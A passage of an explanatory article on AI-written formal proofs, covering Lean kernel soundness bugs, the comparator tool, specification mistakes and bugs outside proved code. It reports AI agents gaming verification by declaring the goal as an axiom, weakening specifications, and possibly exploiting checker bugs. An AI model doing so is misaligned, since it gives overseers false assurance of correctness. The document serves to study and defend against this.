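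Agents found faster versions of 156 out of 189 small functions. In the 17 applications, they proved 92 improvements, which made the affected functions 1.9 times faster on average but the applications as a whole only 1.12 times faster, because an application spends most of its time in other code. For example, if a function takes a quarter of the running time, doubling its speed makes the whole program only 1/(0.75 + 0.125), or about 1.14, times as fast.

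### Fitting in with existing programs

A replacement also has to be compatible with other software. Keel reads the same proofs as BCF's checker and connects to the kernel in the same places. In tests with real eBPF programs, it loaded exactly the same files as BCF's checker. On a separate set of 1,891 proofs, it accepted every proof that BCF's checker accepted, as well as 16 valid proofs that BCF's checker rejected.

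The behavior of large applications is harder to match, because users may depend on rare options, the exact wording of error messages, or the exit code a program returns when it fails. Ye, Ghai and colleagues ported programs to Lean, then ran the old and new versions on the same inputs and compared their output, exit codes and the files they changed. They used separate agents to write the ports and many of the tests, so that a misunderstanding in the code was less likely to recur in the tests.

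None of this proves that a port matches the original program. The theorem f = f′ compares two Lean functions, so if the port differs from the original in a way the tests missed, the faster version will differ in the same way.

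## Whether a checked proof can be trusted

No one will read the millions of lines behind the Signal theorems or the library proofs. People believe these proofs because a proof checker accepted them, so it matters how a checker can go wrong and whether anyone would notice.

### What the checker does

Tactics such as "apply" and "lia" build a *proof term*, an expression that records every step of the argument. They do not establish anything by themselves, and the checker examines the finished term.

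The lemma that ProofCoder's agent proved about a C array shows how this works. Its hypothesis H_inv said that t[k] fits in 32 bits for every k with 0 < k < i. To the checker, H_inv is a function with three inputs: a number k, a proof that 0 < k, and a proof that k < i. Its output is a proof that t[k] fits in 32 bits. If a is a proof of 0 < j and b is a proof of j < i, the term for the agent's first case is

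H_inv j a b

The checker confirms that each input is of the right kind, works out that the whole term proves the bound for t[j], and compares that bound with the goal. If b proved only j ≤ i, the checker would reject the term, regardless of what had produced it.

A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets the checker accept a false statement, which can then be used to prove any other. Suppose a checker accepted 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by n gives 0 = n for every n, so all numbers are equal. Since 0 < 1, we can replace 0 with i and 1 with m to get i < m. This condition failed when the copying loop had no length check, so the checker would now accept a "proof" that the faulty server is safe.

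People can examine a smaller checker more closely for such faults, but designers disagree about how much a checker needs to contain. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* criticises Lean for putting too much in its proof checker, which Lean calls the kernel, but acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. One of the harder jobs in Lean's checker is handling data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, considers the theory behind these types plausible but says that the code involves "some hairy bookkeeping", which makes bugs more likely.

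### Axioms, placeholders and altered statements

Even a perfect checker accepts some theorems that nobody has proved. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that they can work on other parts first, and it accepts the theorem with only a warning. Users can also declare an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An agent can declare the desired theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, much as Philipp's agent did with SPARK's pragma Assume.

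Lean's command "#print axioms" exposes both tricks. It lists every axiom that a theorem's proof relies on, directly or through lemmas, including a special one that marks a placeholder. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty type without describing how. Any other axiom needs an explanation. Rute (2025), writing in Lean's discussion forum, allowed that an axiom could stand for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify, but thought that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

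These lists need careful reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files whose authors had mostly promised to avoid the axiom of choice. Eight theorems began to depend on it under a new release of Lean. Their statements had not changed, but Lean was now using a different proof of a basic fact about numbers. The audit also found that a newer command, "lake check", lists the axioms used anywhere in the exported code, including Lean's own basic library, so its list contained the axiom of choice even for a project whose only theorem used no axioms.

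A third trick is to change what the statement means. For instance, a file could redefine + so that 2 + 2 equals 5. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six small misleading files, five "proving" that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is prime. Lean reported a successful build for all six. Listing the axioms exposed two, and running the checker again exposed one that had told Lean to skip it. The other three changed a definition or a type and passed every automatic check, including one by a second proof checker. Only someone who read the statement and its definitions would have noticed the changes.

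### Rechecking a proof outside the agent's reach

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* divides proofs into honest ones, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group as a precaution, not because of a finding about any particular model.

The precaution makes sense because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is building the proof. This feature, called metaprogramming, lets people write their own tactics and notation. It also lets an agent's code run in the same process as the proof checker and interfere with it, so a success message from that process is weak evidence that the proof is valid.

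Lean's comparator tool separates the two. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement, with definitions they trust.
2. Comparator builds the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is meant to keep the code away from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof terms as plain data, which cannot run anything.
4. Outside the sandbox, it loads this data and runs the proof checker on it again.
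5. It confirms that the proved statement matches the challenge file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

The last step would catch an agent that weakened its specification, as Spiwack's agent did. Rute had asked for such a tool in May 2025, and argued that the developers should treat any failure in it as seriously as a bug in the proof checker.

According to the Lean Language Reference, the result is meaningful only if the sandbox is safe and the challenge file is correct. The challenge file is easy to check for a theorem with a one-line statement, but for the Signal proof it would have to include or import all 26,000 trusted lines.

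### The soundness bugs of 2026

Comparator still relies on a proof checker. Breitner says that over many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them.

The problem also affected Rocq, the proof assistant used for Anthropic's 239 library theorems. A researcher using Claude found seven soundness bugs in it, each of which could have let Rocq accept a false statement. The bugs would undermine one of the 239 theorems only if its proof exploited them, deliberately or by accident. Rerunning the proofs on a corrected version of Rocq would show whether any did.

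Patrick Hulin found Lean's first bug of July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let code running alongside the proof checker make the checker accept any theorem. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* announced the fix and explained that such code could already subvert the checker in more direct ways, and that comparator was unaffected.

The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

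Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no placeholders. Both Lean and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. But the proof exploited a missing check in how Lean's proof checker handled certain data types. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a falsehood and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers had a correction ready one hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that comparator could not have stopped the false proof, because the fault was in the checker that comparator runs.

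Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped search for more bugs using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* classifies the resulting corrections, which gives this picture of the summer:

| Release | New soundness bugs corrected | Bugs that could get past comparator on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | 0 |
| 28 July | 1 | 1 |
| 10 August | 3, plus one possible | 1 |

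Nanoda caught all the mistakes that OpenAI helped find. On 20 August, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) added a fault in Lean's proof checker to the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

### Why two checkers can fail together

Lean's developers recommend giving an exported proof to several checkers written by different people. This is very effective against accidental errors. If two checkers each missed one false proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both would miss only one in a million.

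But someone trying to deceive the checkers does not choose false proofs at random. They need only one false proof that both checkers accept.

Lean's checker and nanoda, a separate checker, both accepted Kumar's disproof because of unrelated bugs. Lean's checker never examined one expression in the disproof. Nanoda did examine that expression but wrongly accepted it. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about the nanoda bug.

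A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped either, because its author had carried over the relevant part of Lean's own checker, including the bug. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for comparing them, but that number overstates the protection if some of them share code or were built on the same misunderstanding.

Another option is to prove that a checker is correct. Breitner first tried to build a checker that justified each step in set theory as it checked a proof, similar to the validators in CompCert, but this was too slow. He then supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a checker with a single proof that covers everything it could accept. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

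The proof works by interpreting each statement as a set and each proof of that statement as a member of the set. A false statement such as 0 = 1 becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepts a proof of a statement, the theorem guarantees that the statement's set has a member, so the statement cannot be 0 = 1.

The guarantee has two limits. First, it assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Second, Lean's official checker confirmed con-leche's proof, so a soundness bug in that checker could in principle have let a mistake through.

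A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could also make con-leche give a wrong answer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that exploited a runtime fault. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then used Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, refines the original. Con-ron uses Rust's compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's.

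Since October 2026, Lean has included both of these checkers along with nanoda and lean4lean. The command "lake check --paranoid" runs all four, plus the official checker and a version of it that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

### The Xena project's tests

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) turns these precautions into four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. The occasion was OpenAI's release in October of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. The post, from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, rejects both the view that Lean code guarantees a paper is right and the view that the summer's bugs make Lean worthless. The questions are:

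1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official proof checker?

The first requires human judgement. The second can require a lot of memory. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at 13 million lines, used up all the memory on the Xena author's computer, and he would not make claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The Signal proof is about half as long as the Fermat proof. Anthropic's library proofs are easier to rerun because each harness has its own, much shorter proof.

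Code that compiles today may also stop compiling later. Of the 26 files that Artificial Wasteland audited, two failed under the newest release of Lean, and only one of the 25 sets of instructions for checking them named the version to use. Anyone who publishes a proof for others to check should therefore state the exact Lean version.

Comparator and a list of axioms answer the third question. For the fourth, the best available evidence is agreement among several current checkers.

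Eight days after the post appeared, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and volunteers applied all four tests within about a day. The first test was easy because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

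*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records further checks. All 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled, and its main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so nobody had tampered with the definitions they contain. Nanoda took just under 28 minutes to check the full proof.

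### Do the bugs undermine AI-written proofs?

A checked proof may still be flawed, because training a model to pass the checker also rewards it for exploiting soundness bugs. The post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* describes a $256 bet between two formal methods specialists, Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that is flawed but passes comparator, and that experienced Lean users will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement being proved.

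Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Max replies that some of the bugs OpenAI reported might have been found because a model was cheating during training, though he has no evidence of this. Philipp and Spiwack found that agents take simpler shortcuts, so it would be unwise to assume that they will never exploit a bug in Lean unasked.

Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, also expects models to try to fool the proof checker, but he thinks people will catch them. An exported proof is inert data, so investigators can safely examine it in many ways, and a trick that fools the checker will often look odd when examined another way. For example, if someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the checker. Max accepts that everyone who reviewed that disproof,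 including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

Some critics go further and think proof assistants cannot withstand a determined adversary. According to a reply quoted in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, the cause is a lack of effort by Lean's developers, not any fundamental difficulty. The developers' work since July supports this explanation, because they fixed the known bugs quickly and now ship verified checkers.

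A soundness bug also does limited lasting damage, because anyone who has kept a proof can run it through the corrected checker. If the proof still passes, it did not depend on the bug. The evidence so far therefore favours trusting AI-written proofs that outsiders have rechecked with several current tools, but gives much less reason to trust a proof that only its producer has run, on one version of one checker.

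Security proofs are less likely than famous theorems to get this scrutiny. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts because it is so surprising, whereas a theorem that a compression library never crashes confirms what everyone hoped. Nobody is likely to spend two days looking for tricks in each of 239 such theorems. However, people can run the software. If a fuzzer crashes the exact program that was proved never to crash, something in the trusted base must be wrong. There is no such easy test for a false theorem about secrecy.

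Size makes rechecking harder still. Thomas worries most about a small trick hidden in a very large proof, since language models can easily produce 100 million lines. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running independent checkers does not scale that far. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on letting independent checkers recheck only the parts that changed.

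## Whether the specification says what people meant

Even a flawless proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. No proof can rule this out, because an intention is not a mathematical object that a theorem could be about. A person eventually has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is what they wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, concludes that only the user can settle whether a specification is right. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, adds that for most software the answer depends on the outside world, so a better programming language cannot provide it.

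### An empty list and a false Fermat theorem

Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and we specify that the output must be in order:

for all i < j: out[i] ≤ out[j]

Every correct sorting program satisfies this. So does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, as Amster, Baker and colleagues point out in *claimcheck* (2026), because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. It isn't enough to add that every number in the input must appear in the output, since a program could then turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The missing condition is that each number occurs equally often in both lists:

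for all v: count(v, out) = count(v, in)

Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require every common element to appear in the result.

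The Xena Project gives an example of the opposite mistake, a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false.

The Fermat mistake is easier to discover than the sorting mistake. Every attempt to prove the Fermat statement fails because it is too strong, and eventually someone checks the statement itself. The sorting specification is too weak, so the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to check what was proved. A statement that is too strong causes harm when another proof assumes it, because anything can be proved from a false assumption.

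### How specifications go wrong

A specification that is too weak can leave out a security check. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its servers recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once, but the specification did not require this. Researchers disabled the check with a small patch, and the system still passed verification. If the requests were payments, an attacker could then have resent one and had it paid twice.

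A specification can also be *vacuous*, meaning that its assumptions can never all be true at once. For example, someone verifying OpenSSL's heartbeat code might assume that a record has at least 19 bytes, the smallest valid size, and at most 16 kilobytes, the limit in the standard. If they write the limit as 16 in a formula that counts bytes, no record satisfies both conditions, so every program meets the specification, including the one with the Heartbleed bug.

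AI systems make this kind of mistake. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave AI translators deliberately false steps of reasoning to put into Lean. One step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. A model called Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. When the step had the correct value, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

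Sometimes a theorem is true of the model, but the model doesn't match the software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the textbook model of the algorithm behind Etcd, which had little to do with Etcd's own code.

A security example comes from libcrux, a cryptographic library by Cryspen, the company that supplied Signal's ML-KEM code. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, the standard prescribes

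(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), the formal specification for expanding a number instead added 1664, the correct constant for shortening one. With d = 1, the specification therefore expanded 0 to 832.

The program used the right formula and the specification had a wrong constant, so an attempt to prove that the program met the specification would have failed and exposed the error. But the project's build settings accepted the proof without checking it, even though its documentation listed the module as fully verified. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts this as one of four errors in the specifications and proofs of Cryspen's libraries. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* had stated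 that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

A tool can also introduce a wrong model. Kobeissi (2026) argues in *Verification Facade* that the Rust translator hax can distort behaviour that matters for security.

Finally, a specification can omit what an attacker does. The proof of the copying loop assumed n ≤ m, which was legitimate because the program checked the length first. Suppose someone verified the whole server under the same assumption. The theorem would be true even if the server had no length check, because it would cover only honest senders. The stream library that Lim and colleagues invented has a similar gap, since its theorem covers a program that reads once but not one that reads twice.

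### Testing a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches an intention, but people can test it, much as they test a program. The simplest way is to try it on examples. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use four kinds of example. They illustrate these with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, where positions count from 0 and −1 means "not found":

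| Example | The specification should | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept | Requiring each number to be larger than the last |
| Invalid input: 3, 2, 3 | Reject | Not requiring the list to be sorted |
| Right answer: 24 is at −1 in the first list | Accept | Allowing only numbers that are in the list |
| Wrong answer: 20 is at 3 in the first list | Reject | Allowing any position that holds a 20 |

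Examples that the specification should reject are harder to collect, but they matter most for security because they show which faulty programs it would accept. Agarwal and colleagues took many of theirs from programming contests in which competitors write inputs to break one another's solutions. Of the specifications written by GPT-5.3 Codex, 77% passed when tested only on examples they should accept, and 58% passed when tested on all four kinds of example.

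The user can also judge which outputs are correct. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. If the task is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

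#### Programs that should fail

Another test is to break the program on purpose and see whether verification still succeeds. In *MutDafny*, Amaral (2025) automated this with 40 kinds of small change, such as altering a constant, and applied it to 794 Dafny programs. Amaral examined by hand some of the altered programs that still passed, and five of them revealed weak specifications. DeepMind's researchers similarly put two old bugs back into Signal's code.

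An altered program may pass because the change did not affect its behaviour, so Silva and colleagues also look for an input on which the original and altered programs give different results. One of their examples calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. With one rung at a height of 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also meets the specification.

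They also show how to prove that a specification is not weak in this sense. If Q(x, y) means that the specification allows output y for input x, the statement to prove is

for every valid x: if Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂

The specifications of all 3,910 programs in the collection were classified as weak or strong, and 3,323 of them, or 85%, were weak. Existing labels were unreliable. In one benchmark, 70% of the specifications labelled strong in single-program files were weak.

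A specification that allows only one output may still prescribe the wrong one, as libcrux's did. Some good specifications deliberately allow several outputs, such as seL4's abstract specification, which lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run.

#### Consequences that should follow

We can also test a specification by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it. A sorted list should be as long as the original, but this doesn't follow from a specification that only requires the output to be in order, so the failed proof shows that a requirement is missing. The integrity theorem for seL4 was a test of this kind. It showed that the kernel's abstract specification limits what programs can change.

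To detect a vacuous specification, we can try to prove something absurd from its assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The tool was a response to a case in which an AI system judged a theorem about a mathematical function to be faithful to its source, but a later review found that the theorem's assumptions could not all be true.

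The test works only if the consequence is well chosen. For every input, the faulty ML-KEM specification satisfies an obvious requirement, that expanding a number and then shortening it gives back the original. With d = 1, for example, it expands 0 to 832, and shortening 832 gives (2 × 832 + 1664) / 3329, which rounds down to 0. The simpler requirement that 0 should expand to 0 exposes the error for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10. Symbolic Software reports that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input, but for d = 11, the other value that ML-KEM uses, both formulas expand 0 to 0. The smallest input that reveals the error there is 2, which should expand to 3 but expands to 4.

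#### Independent versions

If two people formalise the same requirement separately, they can compare the results by proof or by running both on the same inputs. Any difference points to a mistake in at least one version, but the comparison won't reveal a misunderstanding that both share. Anthropic and Theorem made this kind of comparison by running random programs on both their Python interpreter and CPython.

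Amster and colleagues use one model to translate the formal specification back into English and a second model to compare the translation with the original requirement. The first model isn't given the requirement, because it would then be more likely to describe what was intended instead of what was specified. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification kept all but the last. The translation therefore described removing the last element, and the second model detected the difference.

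This method scored 88% to 93% across four formal languages, where the score averages the share of correct specifications accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. A single model given both texts scored 80% to 84%. But most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean statements, the method caught 88% of the errors, while a single model with similar guidance caught 96%. A missed error usually does more harm to security than a false alarm, so the guided single model may be preferable for Lean.

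### How often AI-written specifications are right

Agarwal and colleagues tested AI-written specifications for programming contest problems, and Ma and colleagues tested ones written for real software issues. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a harder task by giving models a requirement and a C program that did not meet it, without telling them that the program was wrong.

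| Study | Tasks | Faithful specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 contest problems | 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 51% for Claude Opus 4.6, 22–26% for three open models |
| Ma and colleagues | 500 software issues | 46–61% for Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the verifier |
| Wang and colleagues | 903 incorrect C programs | 24–26% for three models, including GPT-5.5 |

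Newer models may do better. The results from Wang and colleagues are also probably too low, because the researchers turned off the models' reasoning mode and could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications.

Wrong specifications often had causes other than misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and found that it could write a correct program for 153 of them.

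In the study by Ma and colleagues, the specifications were usually right about the functions they covered, but in 42.5% of cases they covered too few. A fix may involve several functions, and a program can meet a specification for two of them while getting a third wrong.

Wang and colleagues report the most worrying result for security. A faithful specification should make verification fail when the program is wrong, but 185 specifications let a wrong program pass. Of these, 74 were too weak. The other 111 were "misled", meaning that they described what the faulty program did instead of what was required. Someone who asks an AI to specify and verify existing code therefore risks getting a specification that includes the code's bugs as required behavior, and a proof that the code meets it.

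Cornish and colleagues found a similar tendency in eight AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. All four systems trained specifically for this task often turned false statements into provable ones, and the ones that were better at translating true statements did this more often. The other four, which were general-purpose models, did it much less often.

Asking another model to review the specification catches only some of these errors. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.

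### Has the bottleneck moved?

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. They were responding to Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic and had used Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's libraries, getting 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus agree that this is an excellent way to find bugs. But they don't think the result shows that the code is correct if the same AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the model or the specification.

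The study by Ma and colleagues supports them. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it was given a correct specification, but when it wrote its own, it did hardly any better than without verification. For changes of this size, the specification was the harder part.

For larger programs, proofs can still be the bottleneck. For example, the broader harnesses by Lim and colleagues are better specifications than the original ones but will be harder to prove safe.

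In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved. When proofs took years, he argues, readers could assume that researchers had chosen a worthwhile property, because their reputations depended on it and other experts examined the work. He guesses that AI has since increased the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, so readers can now infer much less from the label.

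There is good evidence that the label misleads. The Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might assume so. Naming the property that was proved would prevent that misunderstanding. It would not have helped with libcrux, because the property could have been precisely named "expands numbers as the ML-KEM standard requires" and the specification would still have defined it incorrectly.

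These worries apply less to a basic property like crash freedom, which needs little specification of its own, as the theorems generated automatically by Anthropic and Theorem show. But someone still has to specify how other programs may use a library. Across 29 libraries, Lim and colleagues' broader harnesses needed 234 rules about the order of calls, for example that a program may read a stream only after opening it. Two libraries needed no rules and one needed 33. The extra work was modest because AI agents extracted the rules from the code and documentation, and people only had to review the results.

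Another reply is that specifications are much shorter than code, so people can check them by reading. The sorting specification takes two lines, fewer than most sorting programs. But a specification can depend on many definitions. DeepMind's theorems about Signal depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model. In mathematics, the Xena Project cites a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library.

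It also cites the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena author has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. A successful proof is useful evidence for a statement as demanding as the classification, but it doesn't show that a specification is strong enough.

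Even a short specification needs careful checking. The wrong constant in libcrux was in a one-line formula, and it stayed there from August 2024 until Symbolic Software reported it in February 2026.

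## Attacks and faults that lie outside the proof

A program can have a valid proof of the right specification and still let an attacker in, because the proof takes for granted how everything around the program behaves. The copying loop, for example, is safe if n ≤ m. On a real server, other code works out n and m, a library or runtime system supplies the buffers, a compiler translates the loop, and an operating system and a processor run it. A proof about the loop's source code typically makes an assumption about each of these layers:

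| Layer | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Other code in the program | It calls the loop only when n ≤ m |
| Runtime system | A request for n bytes yields n bytes |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does |
| Operating system | System calls behave as the model describes |
| Processor and memory | Instructions have the effects in the manual, and no others that matter |
| Configuration and people | The verified version is the one running, and nobody gives away the password |

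The machine-code proofs for the OSS-Fuzz libraries and Signal do not need the assumption about the compiler, but they depend on most of the other assumptions.

### Two bugs in lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which the author had Claude attack lean-zip, the Lean compression library with a proof that decompression undoes compression. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The author also removed the optional links to the original zlib, leaving only Lean code to test.

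Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, decompression and compression. It used AddressSanitizer and similar tools to expose silent memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files based on past zlib vulnerabilities. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found two bugs.

An attacker could reach both bugs through the same missing check in lean-zip's archive parser. A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file it contains. The parser called Lean's runtime system to read that many bytes without checking the number against the archive's real size. OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug was the same kind of mistake, since the code used a length chosen by the sender without checking it.

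One bug allowed a denial-of-service attack. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes could make the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program checks the sizes first and handles such a file without trouble.

The other bug was a buffer overflow in the runtime system. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, because each array starts with a 24-byte header. If an archive claimed a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was

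(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23

which wraps round to 23 in 64-bit arithmetic. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then copied data from the file past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug, so it could affect any Lean program that let an attacker choose how many bytes to read. The developers corrected it in the Lean Language Reference's release of 14 April, which checks these sums and reports an out-of-memory error if one overflows.

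Both bugs were in parts of the program that the proofs leave out, and critics of the post's title objected that Lean had never proved that code correct. They are right that the theorem is still true and that fixing the runtime and the parser requires no change to the proof. The author replied that users run the whole program, and that someone who loses money to a buffer overflow will not care which layer it was in. Judging the whole program is the better way to assess security, because an attacker can use any part of it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* had stated the theorem accurately but also presented lean-zip as evidence that "AI can convert production software to a verified form today", which readers could easily take to mean the whole library.

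The clean result for the proved code is also weaker evidence for the proof than it seems. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, most of which Lean prevents in ordinary Lean code even without a proof. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, called the code unusually memory-safe and credited Lean's type system.

### Verified servers and the code around them

An older paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with much stronger theorems. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, feeding it faulty network traffic and disk errors, and checking whether bugs from one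 system also occurred in the others.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications, including IronFleet's, which lacked a rule about repeated requests. The other three were in the verification tools.

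Most of the shim bugs came from a wrong assumption about the outside world:

- Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data.
- Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data.
- Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not treat line breaks inside a command specially. A client could hide a second command inside the first, and the server would carry out both.

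One crash happened inside verified code. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a verified function on another server called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The function's logic was correct, but the proof treated memory as unlimited.

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols themselves. For comparison, they looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. This suggests that the proofs prevented a real type of error. But those 12 were only about 2% of the 555 reports in the sample, so verifying only the protocol would have prevented few of the reported bugs. About 70% of the reports concerned storage on a single machine or management tools. The deployed systems have many more features than the verified prototypes, so the totals are not directly comparable.

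### The gap between two Wi-Fi proofs

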